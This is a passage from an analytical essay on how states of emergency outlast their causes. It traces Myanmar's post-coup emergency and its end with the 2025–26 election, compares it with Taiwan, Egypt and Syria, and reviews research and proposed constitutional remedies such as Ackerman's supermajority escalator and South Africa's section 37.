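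After that, the junta mainly cited the war to justify its extensions. In July 2023 Min Aung Hlaing said there was still "unrest" (ThePrint's *Myanmar junta extends state of emergency by another six months*). In January 2024 the junta said it needed to continue "combatting terrorists" (Malay Mail's *Statement*, 2024). In July 2024 Min Aung Hlaing asked for time to prepare "valid and accurate ballots" and carry out a census, but state television blamed his opponents' "terrorist acts" for the earlier failure to hold a vote, Frontier Myanmar reported. In January 2025 the junta said a free and fair election required "stability and peace", according to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar extends state of emergency for another 6 months* (2025). Officials still cited the voter lists at times, but they could finish those lists, whereas the war had no foreseeable end.

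The procedure for extending emergency rule also became a formality. Under the constitution, the commander asks for an extension and the president and council consider it. In July 2024 Myint Swe went on medical leave and passed his presidential duties to the commander, Min Aung Hlaing. ABC News' *Myanmar's military regime extends state of emergency by 6 months* describes the council that month as rubber-stamping the request. In January 2025 Min Aung Hlaing, as acting president, put the request to the council himself. CNI Myanmar quotes him as saying, "I present to extend the term of service for another 6 months".

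### How the limit of two extensions gave way

Before the third extension, Myint Swe asked the Constitutional Tribunal whether it would be lawful. Under Article 425 of the constitution, the council may "normally" permit two extensions, and Myanmar's authorities argued that the situation was not normal. According to Eleven Media, the Tribunal agreed that the situation was extraordinary and that a third extension conformed with the constitution. The Tribunal's decisions are final under Article 324. Egypt's government, by contrast, kept to the letter of its own limit by letting each emergency lapse for a few days.

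In August 2021, Min Aung Hlaing had read the same rule as a firm limit. He now conceded that Article 425 allowed only two extensions of an emergency, but said the situation was unusual and one more extension was appropriate, VOV World reported.

If an abnormal situation lifts the limit on extensions, the limit can hardly ever apply, because a nationwide emergency under Article 417 already requires an attempt to seize the country's sovereignty by force or other wrongful means. Still, the word "normally" must mean something, and the army may well have put it in the constitution it drafted to allow itself more extensions. The Tribunal's reading also sets no new maximum, as the analyst Ye Tun pointed out in DMG's *Extension of emergency rule casts further doubt on election prospects*. He predicted that the army might renew the emergency more than three times. A year later Myint Swe announced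 the fifth extension and said at the same meeting that there would be another in August if necessary, according to The Irrawaddy's *Junta Prepared to Extend Myanmar’s State of Emergency Again in August* (2024).

The Tribunal was not independent either. Under the constitution, the president and the speakers of both houses each nominate three judges, subject to parliament's approval. But Noel writes that the army's governing council appointed a new bench on 8 February 2021, after the commander had reportedly forced the sitting judges to resign. The lawyer Gyi Myint told Than Lwin Times (2023) that judges installed by Min Aung Hlaing could not lawfully approve his extension, and that Article 425 did not mean what the judges claimed. After the fourth extension, the justice minister of the National Unity Government, a rival government formed by the army's opponents, spoke of a "blatant violation"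 of the army's own constitution, according to Myanmar Now's *Myanmar regime extends military rule for the fourth time*.

### Whether the emergency produced its own threat

Ethnic armed groups had fought the army in Myanmar's border regions for decades before the coup. Even so, more than 71 per cent of voters had turned out for the 2020 election, and the emergency order mentioned no insurgency. Mass protests followed the coup, and security forces fired live ammunition into the crowds. By 1 August 2021 the authorities had killed 939 people, according to a count by the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners that Michigan Public cites. Armed resistance was by then growing in towns and the countryside. Ghoshal (2026), in *Myanmar’s army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN relationship*, writes that the coup "triggered a nationwide civil war".

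On this view, the army used the emergency to give its coup a legal form, the coup provoked the war, and the war became the reason for prolonging the emergency. The army's list of enemies supports this. In January 2023 the commander blamed the violence on a committee of members of parliament elected in 2020, the National Unity Government and the People's Defence Force militias, all of which were formed after the coup.

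Min Aung Hlaing gave the army's account in a speech in August 2021, calling members of Suu Kyi's party "terrorists" and accusing them of inciting violence since the coup (DW's *Myanmar junta promises elections by 2023*, 2021). His opponents did choose to take up arms, and soldiers and police were dying. But the party had won an election, and he had removed it from office by force before this violence began.

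It is harder to say what emergency law added to the coup. The army would probably have met the same resistance if it had seized power without citing Article 417, since people were defending an elected government and few can have cared which article the generals invoked. The law helped the army later, when it wanted to extend the emergency. Article 425 requires the commander to explain why he has not finished his task, and nothing prevents him from citing resistance to his own rule, so greater resistance to the emergency gave him a stronger case for extending it.

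By 2023 the danger was real, though the authorities had caused it, and they could not have held a safe vote in much of the country. They could have tried to reduce the danger by recognising the 2020 results, but they showed no sign of considering it. By then this might not have been enough, because the elected members had adopted a charter for a new federal constitution in March 2021 and some of the ethnic armies had grievances much older than the coup. Recognising the results would have had a much better chance of working in the first weeks after the coup, when most of the opposition was still unarmed.

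### The end of the emergency and the elections of 2025–26

The seventh extension ran out on 31 July 2025, and the army ended the emergency. Article 427 gives the council legislative, executive and judicial power until a new president takes office, so power did not return to a parliament. Min Aung Hlaing became chairman of a new State Security and Peace Commission and remained acting president and commander-in-chief. The authorities also put more than sixty townships under martial law that day.

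Although the army had argued its way around the limit on extensions, it met the six-month deadline for the election. Voting took place in three phases and finished on 25 January 2026, a few days early.

Suu Kyi's party could not stand because the election commission had dissolved it in 2023, and it called for a boycott of the vote. Formosa Deportiva's *Forgotten conflicts* (2026) reports that voters could choose among 57 registered parties, most of them loyal to the army's ally, the USDP. It also cites United Nations figures showing that 324 men and 80 women were arrested under laws "protecting the election", some of them for ordinary posts online.

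Much of the country could not vote. Min Aung Hlaing later said 102 of 330 townships were affected and promised them special elections in 2027 (The Pioneer's *Myanmar’s president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan*, 2026). Turnout was between 52 and 56 per cent in each phase. The lower house filled 264 of its 330 elected seats. The USDP won 231 of them, and 108 of the 157 seats contested in the upper house. With the officers the army appoints, it controlled about 86 per cent of parliament.

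The vote undermines the reason for the delays, because the war had not stopped. Formosa Deportiva reports that more than 15,000 people were killed in 2025 alone. The army could answer that it had now met the test it set in 2023, which was to hold voting in at least half of the districts. But nobody outside the army could check in 2023 or 2024 whether the country had failed that test, and the army justified the later extensions with a broader demand for peace and stability, which Myanmar still lacked when people voted.

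### Whether power changed hands

On 3 April 2026 the new parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes. The runner-up, Nyo Saw, had been his prime minister since the previous July and became first vice-president. Min Aung Hlaing took office on 10 April. Xinhua's *Profile* (2026) lists the posts he has held since the coup, with no gap between them: chairman of the governing council, prime minister, acting president and president.

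Formally, this was the promised handover. Myanmar again has a sitting parliament, which elected a president for a fixed term. In a speech marking his first hundred days, Min Aung Hlaing said his government had laid "important foundations" and described a five-year plan for a democratic, federal country. He also said he had held talks with 13 ethnic armed groups. Some governments have accepted the change. China received him on a state visit in June, and SGGP's *Myanmar President arrives in Hanoi, beginning official visit to Vietnam* reports that Vietnam's ambassador spoke of a "new government" when Min Aung Hlaing visited Hanoi.

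The army's opponents rejected the election long before it took place. Kyaw Moe Tun, Myanmar's UN representative, who opposes the army, called it a "sham" in January 2025 (JURIST's *Myanmar extends state of emergency day before military coup anniversary*, 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged it neither free nor fair, and the former UN special rapporteur Tom Andrews urged governments to reject the results. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) still kept Myanmar's leaders out of its summit in November 2026, but offered to gradually readmit them if they made progress on its peace plan.

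The critics are right in substance, because the army removed the party that had won, set the terms on which others could compete, and then gave the presidency to the man who had promised to hand over power. This is close to what Questiaux called an institutionalised emergency, in which a regime builds its position into permanent institutions.

Min Aung Hlaing gave up command of the army to General Ye Win Oo on 30 March 2026. Article 418 gives all power to the commander-in-chief in a nationwide emergency, so if Min Aung Hlaing declared another one as president, he would hand power to Ye Win Oo. This may make him more reluctant to declare one, but it does not put in office the party that voters chose in 2020.

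He also has less need for a state of emergency. More than 100,000 people have died in the war, according to *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026), and the fighting continues. In November 2026 he told parliament that he planned a peace conference and aimed to end the fighting within his five-year term. A state newspaper reported that the conference would be in February 2028. If the conference is delayed, he will not have to ask any council for more time in office.

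## Why these emergencies lasted

The table puts the same five questions to Taiwan, Egypt, Syria and Myanmar.

| | Taiwan, 1948–1991 | Egypt, 1981–2012 | Syria, 1963–2011 | Myanmar, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised what, and for when? | The 1947 constitution promised elections every three or six years | Mubarak promised no handover; the army promised one in 2011, with a deadline it could move | The Assads promised to use the emergency less, without a date | The army promised an election after one year, then by August 2023 |
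| What threat did the rulers name? | The Communist "rebellion" | Islamist militants, later terrorism and drug trafficking | Internal revolt and Israel, at various times | Election fraud, then armed resistance |
| Who certified the threat? | From 1960, the president alone | A parliament that the ruling party controlled | The government, which never had to renew the emergency | The army's commander and a council with an army majority |
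| How did the emergency postpone the handover? | Directly, through longer terms for president and legislators; indirectly, through military trials | Indirectly, through detention and military trials of rivals | Probably very little, since the constitution kept rivals out | Directly, by moving the election date |
| How did it end, and what survived? | The president ended it after a court gave the old legislators a deadline; a weaker emergency power survived | It lapsed after an uprising; later governments declared new emergencies and moved powers into ordinary law | The president lifted it during an uprising and put similar powers into ordinary law | The army ended it before an election that led to its commander becoming president |

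Four cases are too few to show which cause mattered most. They can still narrow the range of plausible explanations, because each of the common ones fits at least one case poorly.

### Threats without a clear end

An emergency declared because of a war can end with the war. Egypt's government lifted its 1967 emergency in 1980, a year after making peace with Israel. No treaty marks the end of a struggle against terrorism or subversion, so one would expect emergencies declared for those reasons to last longer. Taiwan's emergency is the best evidence for this, because it was supposed to end with victory in a war that the government had stopped planning to fight. Syria's is also evidence, because its government cited a new danger whenever an old one faded.

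An open-ended threat makes an emergency easier to defend, but how long the emergency lasts also depends on whether the government wants to end it. After 2006, Egypt's emergency had a clear end condition, the passage of a promised anti-terrorism law, but the government left the bill unfinished. The governments of Taiwan and Myanmar ended their emergencies even though the enemy was still there.

Emergency powers may also help create the threat. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, which covers 147 constitutions in democracies since 1816, argues that such powers give leaders a reason to invite crises, and that leaders without constraints may act in ways that provoke violence. Myanmar's army was not an elected government, but the war that followed its coup fits the second claim.

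### Rulers who certify their own necessity

In all four cases, the ruler or a body the ruler controlled certified that the emergency continued. Myanmar is the most extreme example, because Min Aung Hlaing eventually submitted his own request for an extension to the council. In Egypt, parliament voted on each renewal, but Mubarak's party controlled it.

A ruler's power to certify his own emergency explains how it can continue after the danger has faded, but not why he would want it to. Sadat, who had this power, ended an emergency in 1980, as did Lee Teng-hui in 1991 and Bashar al-Assad in 2011. Lee ended his with the same sole authority that Chiang Kai-shek had used to stay in office. The two men differed in what they stood to gain or lose and in the outside pressure they faced.

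### What rulers and officials stood to lose

An emergency that disables the opposition removes some of the pressure to end it. Egypt is the clearest example, because a military court convicted the opposition leader Khairat al-Shatir. Taiwan's ban on new parties had a similar purpose, until the government let one form in 1986. Syria is a weaker example, since ordinary courts there also jailed the Assads' critics. In Myanmar the emergency had nearly the opposite effect, because it turned a party that had won an election into part of an armed resistance, which was much harder for the army to deal with.

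Officials may also want an emergency to continue because their own posts depend on it. This was plainly true of the delegates to Taiwan's National Assembly, who repealed the Temporary Provisions only once they were going to lose their seats anyway. Egypt's members of parliament didn't need the emergency to keep their seats, since elections continued under it, but they still renewed it, presumably out of loyalty to the party that had put them in parliament. In Myanmar, some officers even lost their posts because of the emergency, which shut down a parliament in which the army held a quarter of the seats.

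Rulers seldom admit that they fear prosecution, so it is harder to find evidence that this fear led them to prolong emergencies. The danger can be real. Egyptian prosecutors put Mubarak on trial within six months of his resignation, and in 2024 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court requested an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing over crimes against the Rohingya minority. But Min Aung Hlaing needed to stay in power to protect himself, which he can do as president as well as under an emergency. He let the emergency end once an election that his opponents could not win was in sight. Taiwan's rulers gave up their emergency powers even though military courts had convicted thousands of people. They lifted martial law without offering those people new trials, so the officials responsible had less to fear from the change. Taiwan is therefore evidence that rulers with a record of repression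 can give up emergency powers, and it gives some support to the idea that they do so more easily when nobody is about to prosecute them.

Emergencies can outlast the rulers who declared them, because their successors are tempted to use the same powers. The political scientists Lührmann and Rooney argue in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) that even if the opposition wins, it has less reason to restore the old rules while it is still trying to secure its own position. Mohamed Morsi, for example, opposed emergency rule when he ran for president of Egypt but returned to it once in office.

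### The emergency script

The four cases could resemble one another by chance, or because they were chosen for their resemblance. In *States of Emergency as a Script for Undermining Constitutional Government*, Scheppele (2023) looked for a pattern in a larger set, the country studies that the International Commission of Jurists prepared in the early 1980s. The Commission had told its experts to record both what each government did and what legal authority it claimed. Scheppele, a sociologist and constitutional scholar at Princeton, found that most of these emergencies, whatever had set them off, followed a common course that she calls the "emergency script".

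1. Power moves to the executive. Parliament and the courts are often weak already, or step aside.
2. The military takes over civilian work such as policing and detaining suspects.
3. Executive orders replace legislation, and summary procedures replace ordinary trials.
4. The government detains people without trial and bans meetings, so that it decides who may be where.
5. The rules on speech turn round. The government punishes speech that used to be lawful and compels people to talk who used to have a right to silence.
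6. The government hides more of its own work and watches its citizens more closely.
7. The state attacks people who, it claims, are about to attack it.
8. The powers outlast the threat.

She gives examples of the final stage from five countries. In 1967 Greece's military rulers reused emergency laws from 1946–50, although a newer constitution contradicted them. Argentina's generals relied on an emergency of 1974 to legitimise their 1976 coup. In 1962 Colombia's parliament made permanent every emergency decree issued between 1949 and 1958. Ghana and India also reused old emergency laws in new crises.

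Scheppele found that governments make a great deal of law during a crisis, because officials need instructions if the state is to change course suddenly. Schmitt and many later theorists had instead imagined an emergency as a gap in the law. The volume of crisis law may be one reason emergencies are hard to end. As well as lifting the emergency, a new government has to find and repeal the decrees, close the special courts and decide what becomes of their judgments. Egypt's emergency courts kept working after the emergency expired in 2012.

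Egypt follows Scheppele's script most closely. In Syria and Myanmar the army moved first, which still fits because she counts a coup as one way for power to become centralised. Taiwan follows the script until the last stage, when some controls survived in ordinary law but the military trials of civilians and the legislature of the 1940s did not.

The script is a good description of how bad emergencies develop, but learning how common they are requires data that include the harmless ones. The Commission wanted to document human rights under emergency rule, so it had little reason to send experts to places where an emergency had lasted a few weeks and ended quietly. Scheppele also proposes to define an emergency as the form of government that follows the script. Under that definition, a short, orderly emergency hardly counts as one, so one cannot ask how often emergencies go wrong.

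### Emergencies and democratic decline across countries

Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, comparing declared states of emergency with expert ratings of how democratic each country was. The ratings come from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which surveys more than 3,000 country specialists. They showed 54 cases in which democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. Lührmann and Rooney tested whether a decline was more likely under a state of emergency, after allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality.

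Democracies were more likely to go into decline under a state of emergency. Lührmann and Rooney estimated the increase at 59 per cent in *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) and at 75 per cent in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020). Both editions cover sixty democracies over the same years, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on how one builds the model, though its direction did not change. The percentages are relative. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of going into decline, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 3.5 per cent, and most democracies under an emergency would still avoid decline.

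Good Authority reports that 86 per cent of democracies eventually collapsed when an emergency coincided with a significant decline. Without the matching figure for declines that involved no emergency, we cannot tell how much of this the emergency explains, because a democracy already in serious decline may well collapse either way.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared emergencies by cause in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over domestic events caused by people, such as unrest, were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. This difference makes sense if rulers abuse emergencies when they have the opportunity, because unrest gives a government a much better excuse to arrest its critics than an earthquake does.

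Unrest may also damage democracy on its own. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers whether terrorism might do this through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, or a populist style of politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively concludes that the second and third matter most. If so, some of the harm that appears in the data as an effect of emergencies would have happened without any declaration.

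About nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) assembled 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their own constitutions more often than democratic ones. Breaches were also more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, perhaps because a government that expects to lose a vote is tempted to skip it. Myanmar's army similarly bypassed a president who would not have signed the declaration.

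Unlawfulness is a poor measure of the harm an emergency does. The declarations in Taiwan, Syria and Myanmar were legally doubtful, but Mubarak's parliament renewed Egypt's emergency by the proper procedure for three decades. A count of constitutional breaches would not distinguish those renewals from a justified extension after a flood. If 87 per cent of declarations are lawful, much of the misuse probably takes place within the law.

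In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) studied South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey in depth. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of their work, they chose these countries because each had been a firmly established democracy, by V-Dem's ratings, for at least fifteen consecutive years before its democracy declined substantially. They found that emergencies contributed to the decline through formal emergency powers, extraordinary powers that worked in the same way under another name, and rhetoric that presented ordinary political aims as urgent.

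After a failed coup in Turkey in 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government used formal powers under a two-year emergency to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. During the emergency, voters approved constitutional changes that created a new presidential system, under which Erdoğan has kept wide powers to rule by decree since the emergency ended. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez relied more on temporary laws than on declared emergencies. One such law, from 2000, let him legislate alone, and he issued 49 decrees under it. A dataset of declared emergencies could easily leave out such laws.

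South Korea fits poorly in this group, as the Institute concedes. V-Dem still classes it as a democracy, and when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024, crowds, parliamentary staff and hesitant soldiers stopped him within a night, and he lost his office as a result. The Institute also says that many democracies have come through emergencies undamaged. All five countries in the study had declined, so it can trace how emergencies contributed to decline but cannot estimate how often they do.

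### Selection bias

This last problem is a form of selection bias, in which the cases researchers observe differ systematically from those they want to draw conclusions about. It affects the evidence on emergencies in two main ways.

Governments choose whether to declare an emergency, and a government that already means to weaken its opponents has more reason to do so. If ambitious rulers declare many emergencies and also dismantle many democracies, emergencies and democratic decline will occur together even if the declarations have no effect. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this in the title of their first edition, which compares an emergency to a fever, a symptom that may also make the illness worse. They control for a country's economic circumstances, but nobody has a reliable measure of a ruler's intentions.

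Ambitious rulers do not always declare more emergencies. In *States of Emergency*, Alemán, Lee and Woods (2023) analysed emergencies from 1950 to 2010 and found significantly more in dictatorships that allow several parties than in democracies. Within those dictatorships, stronger executives declared fewer emergencies but were more likely to set off a further slide into autocracy. A ruler who already controls the courts and the police may not need the extra powers. This could bias the estimates downwards, because some of the worst governments would be recorded as having no emergency.

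The other distortion is that long emergencies are easier to notice than short ones. Suppose that out of a hundred emergencies, ninety last three months and ten last twenty years. The ten long ones would account for 200 of the 222.5 years spent under emergency rule, or 90 per cent. Anyone who listed the emergencies in force on a given day would find mostly long ones, even though most end quickly. Long emergencies also leave more court cases, exiles and human rights reports, so people write more books about them. Taiwan, Egypt and Syria are in this comparison because their emergencies lasted. They can help explain how a standing emergency survives, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a new emergency is to become one.

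The 2020 pandemic reduced the first distortion somewhat, because a similar threat reached nearly every country at about the same time and no government had chosen it. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) rated the danger to democracy as of April 2020. They put 48 countries at high risk, 34 at medium and 47 at low, excluding countries that were already closed autocracies. Germany, South Korea and Taiwan had contained the virus without giving up democratic standards. But the ratings were forecasts made in the first weeks of the pandemic. The researchers also moved a country up a level if its democracy had been declining beforehand, so the ratings partly rest on the assumption that declining democracies are more likely to abuse an emergency.

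### The case against a ratchet

Many civil libertarians describe emergency powers as a ratchet. They argue that the executive gains power in each crisis and never gives all of it back, so it starts the next crisis with more power than before. The best-known critics of this theory are Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors who think courts should defer to the government during emergencies. They attacked it in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003).

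Critics of the ratchet theory, which holds that executives gain power in each crisis and keep it afterward, argue that its defenders have not identified what stops the power from falling again. If legislators could grant powers in wartime, a majority should be able to withdraw them in peacetime. If withdrawal were impossible, sensible legislators would foresee this and refuse to grant the powers. The theory therefore requires people to keep granting powers in each crisis without learning from the previous one.

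Posner and Vermeule also dispute the history. American presidents have become more powerful over the past century, but technological and demographic change can explain that better than a series of emergencies can. Individual rights expanded over much the same period, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country loses some liberty in each crisis. Some of the harshest measures ended. The United States closed its internment camps for Japanese Americans after the Second World War, and Congress apologised for them in 1988. Vermeule (2008) later clarified that he accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, and that the dispute is over whether they gain more than rational legislators would have given them.

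Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, argue that although emergencies can take away liberties, they often do good by loosening an unjust status quo. The American Civil War led to the abolition of slavery. Women gained the vote after the First World War and entered the workforce in large numbers during the Second. Governments that need soldiers and taxes have to make concessions to the people who supply them, so the right to vote has tended to spread during and after wars.

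Emergencies may last because declaring one can take a single signature, while ending one against the president's wishes takes a majority or more. *Manufactured Emergencies*, in the Yale Law Journal, finds that the US Congress has rarely acted to stop a president once an emergency was under way, partly because undoing one is politically less attractive. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. An emergency's effects may also last through the officials who rise during it. *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* points to the officials who rose during the Second World War and shaped American foreign and defence policy for decades afterwards, an influence that would not show up in figures for government spending.

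Trump's border emergency also supports Posner and Vermeule. Congress had failed to end it, but voters elected Joe Biden, who ended it on his first day in office. (Trump declared another when he returned in 2025.) The most defensible version of their argument seems to be that emergency powers in a democracy can shrink as well as grow, because the person who holds them can lose an election to someone who promised to give them up. This is less convincing for powers that both main parties like having, or for powers that have passed into ordinary law, as in France.

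### Regimes without competitive elections

Posner and Vermeule wrote mainly about the United States. In *Tyrannophobia* (2009), they call the American fear of dictatorship irrational, arguing that the country has never had a dictatorship or come close to one. Whether or not they are right, their claim concerns one country with a long record of contested elections.

Critics of the view that emergency powers tend to persist object mainly that no mechanism explains it. This objection loses most of its force where voters cannot replace the government, because the person who would lose the powers decides whether to keep them. Neither Mubarak's parliament nor the Assads' ever stood in the way. The critics also argue that legislators would foresee the danger. Perhaps a sensible legislator would refuse to grant powers that nobody could take back, but the officers who declared Syria's emergency in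 1963 had no legislature to ask.

The argument about wartime concessions applies a little better to Taiwan. Its government needed public support against a dangerous enemy and opened some national seats to voters during the emergency, but it kept control of the seats that decided who governed.

Constitutional rules also seem to constrain autocrats somewhat. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found signs that even military governments that had come to power in coups were subject to constitutional constraints when they declared emergencies. The brief gaps between Egypt's emergencies after 2017 and the timing of Myanmar's election fit this finding, though both rulers complied only in form and lost very little by doing so. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) cites evidence that emergency provisions shape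 government behaviour in Western democracies and that governments there frequently abuse them to increase repression. It leaves open how far this holds under autocracy.

Emergency powers can recede before a country has fully competitive elections, as they did in Taiwan. Under pressure from protesters and a court, Lee ended the emergency more than a year before voters chose a complete legislature. Elections may have mattered more in keeping those powers from returning. Taiwan's presidents have had to face voters since 1996, and none of them has brought back military trials for civilians in peacetime. Egypt's emergency expired under an elected parliament, but elected government did not survive, and the emergencies came back.

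## Rules written to end emergencies, and how they have worked

Most constitutions set out who may declare an emergency, on what grounds and by what procedure, but contain much less on how it ends. In *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson calls this asymmetry the "exit problem" and argues that emergencies outlast their causes mainly because constitution writers assume that normal government will return by itself, and less because politicians lack will or judges lack courage.

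Democracies have this problem too. In 1961, Article 16 of the French constitution let the president take emergency powers on his own and decide how long to keep them. Charles de Gaulle used it that year against a military revolt in Algeria, and kept the powers for months after the revolt collapsed. Johnson sees Germany as a partial exception, because its Basic Law defines several kinds of emergency and lets parliament end them. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, reads the Basic Law less favourably. Germany's lower house needs a two-thirds majority to declare a "state of defence", the gravest kind, but the emergency then continues until both houses vote to end it, so a government that controls either house can prolong it.

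Rules for ending an emergency can also fail, as Egypt's did under Mubarak. How much each remedy helps depends heavily on who has to apply it.

### Fixed terms, sunset clauses and renewal by another body

A strict fixed term ends an emergency on a set date and allows no renewal. Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and Ackerman counts about ninety of them, none of whom exceeded it. Poland adopted something close to this after emergency rule in the 1980s. Its president may declare an emergency for up to ninety days, and the Sejm, the more powerful house of parliament, may extend it once, for sixty. Ackerman thinks this is too rigid. If the danger lasts longer than 150 days, the government has to choose between breaking the law and giving up powers it still needs. Governments may also try to get round the limit, as Egypt's did by letting each emergency lapse for a few days before declaring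 another.

A sunset clause is more flexible, because the power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, can extend an emergency for up to a year at a time by a simple majority, and it has regularly extended the one in force since the country's founding in 1948. One reason, according to Johnson, is that some Israeli directives are valid only during an emergency. Members who want to keep such a directive have to vote to extend the whole emergency or first persuade the Knesset to re-enact the directive as ordinary law.

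Most sunset clauses let a body other than the government, usually parliament, decide whether to renew. This forces a public debate, but if renewal needs only a simple majority and the governing party has one, the opposition has little power to stop it, however often the vote is held.

### Judicial review of the facts

A court could end an emergency by finding that the danger has passed. Judges rarely do this, partly because the government holds most of the evidence and partly because they would share the blame if an attack followed. Ackerman's example is *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. Justice Hugo Black, whom Ackerman regards as a great civil libertarian, voted with the majority. Lawyers later condemned the ruling almost unanimously, but too late to help the people in the camps. Ackerman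 would have judges protect detainees and enforce the timetable for renewals, and let politicians decide whether the emergency should continue.

In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos suggest a test for cases where a government uses an emergency to make lasting changes. Courts would ask whether the measure has broad support across party lines and whether it unfairly burdens vulnerable groups. This relies less on secret evidence, since judges can check how parties voted much more easily than they can check an intelligence report. Of the three American measures they examine in detail, George W. Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, while Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt and Donald Trump's border wall fail. Fear can also produce agreement, which is one reason Chachko and Linos keep a time limit as well. They intend the test only for stable democracies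 whose courts actively review emergency measures.

### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed requiring increasingly large legislative majorities to renew a state of emergency, a system he called the "supermajoritarian escalator". The government could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. After that, it would need renewal every two months, first by 60 per cent, then by 70 per cent, and then by 80 per cent for every later renewal.

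The table shows the votes in a legislature of 100 members, all of whom take part.

| Vote | Time since the first approval | Votes needed | Members who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | – | 51 | 50 |
| First renewal | 2 to 3 months | 60 | 41 |
| Second renewal | 4 to 5 months | 70 | 31 |
| Third renewal | 6 to 7 months | 80 | 21 |
| Later renewals | Every 2 months | 80 | 21 |

An emergency would end within about half a year unless four-fifths of the members voted to continue it. Ackerman expected this to restrain the government from the start, since a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use his powers sparingly. The rule would also help members who dislike the emergency but are afraid to look weak. They could vote for it immediately after an attack, when it would pass anyway, and vote against it some months later.

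A government that needs opposition votes also has more reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The committees would have complete and immediate access to the government's documents and would report to the rest of the legislature, in secret if necessary, before each vote.

The main objection is that a small minority could end emergency powers the country still needs. If 79 of 100 members correctly believed that the danger continued, they would lose to 21 who were wrong about this or who wanted an unrelated favour in return for their votes.

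Ackerman answers that holding people for months without the usual evidence is worse than holding them for a week, so the government should need wider support as time goes on. If terrorists keep striking with devastating effect, he expects that support to be there. Unlike Poland's rule, the escalator always lets an overwhelming majority extend the emergency. A lapse would not be final either, because the majority needed for a new declaration would fall on the same timetable as it had risen, from 80 per cent to 70 after two months, then to 60, then to a simple majority. The 79 members could restore the emergency after two months if they still wanted it. This also deals with short gaps like Egypt's, since a new declaration three days after the lapse would still need 80 votes.

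I find no comparable safeguard in the four cases.

The answer works best for occasional attacks, which is what Ackerman had in mind. He was writing after 11 September 2001 about terrorists who might kill a great many people but could not replace the American government. Two months without emergency powers may be tolerable after such an attack, because the criminal law continues to operate, but could be far too dangerous during an invasion. Ackerman also accepts that no legal structure would protect civil liberties if terrorist attacks became too frequent.

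### South Africa's section 37

South Africa's 1996 constitution contains a simpler escalator, which Ackerman calls the first in the world. ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2* reproduces section 37, under which a declaration lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months and must follow a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60 per cent. Courts may rule on whether a declaration or an extension is valid.

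South Africa's National Assembly has 400 seats, so the first extension of a state of emergency needs 201 votes and each later one needs 240. This means 161 members can end the emergency by voting against a later extension or staying away. But the requirement never rises above 60 per cent. Ackerman noted that the African National Congress had won 266 seats in 1999, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely without help from any other party. The party fell below 240 seats in 2019 and lost its majority in 2024, so the rule is now a much stronger check.

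Section 37 remains untested because no government has declared an emergency under it. During the deadly riots of July 2021, Daily Maverick (2021) described the legal threshold as exceptionally high, and the president sent in troops without a declaration. The government had already used a separate disaster law for the Covid-19 pandemic. A declaration under that law lasts three months instead of 21 days, according to the Minerva Center's *Emergency Laws and Regulations in South Africa* (2016), and a minister can then prolong it without a vote in the Assembly. The pandemic declaration lasted just over two years. The disaster law does not let the government suspend rights as section 37 does, so using it was not simply a way to evade section 37. Still, a strict emergency clause may lead governments to use a looser law when one is available.

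### France, 2015 to 2017

France's emergency law dates from 1955, early in the Algerian war. It lets the government declare an emergency for twelve days, after which only parliament can prolong it. Parliament did so six times after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

| Extension law | In force until | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | February 2016 | The Paris attacks |
| February 2016 | May 2016 | The continuing terrorist threat |
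| May 2016 | July 2016 | The European football championship and the Tour de France |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | An attack in Nice that killed more than 80 people |
| December 2016 | July 2017 | The coming presidential and parliamentary elections |
| July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a new counter-terrorism law |

Some accounts, including the Transnational Institute's, give five extensions. But the Institute also lists the May 2016 extension as the third and the July 2016 extension as the fourth, and Parliament passed two more after that, making six.

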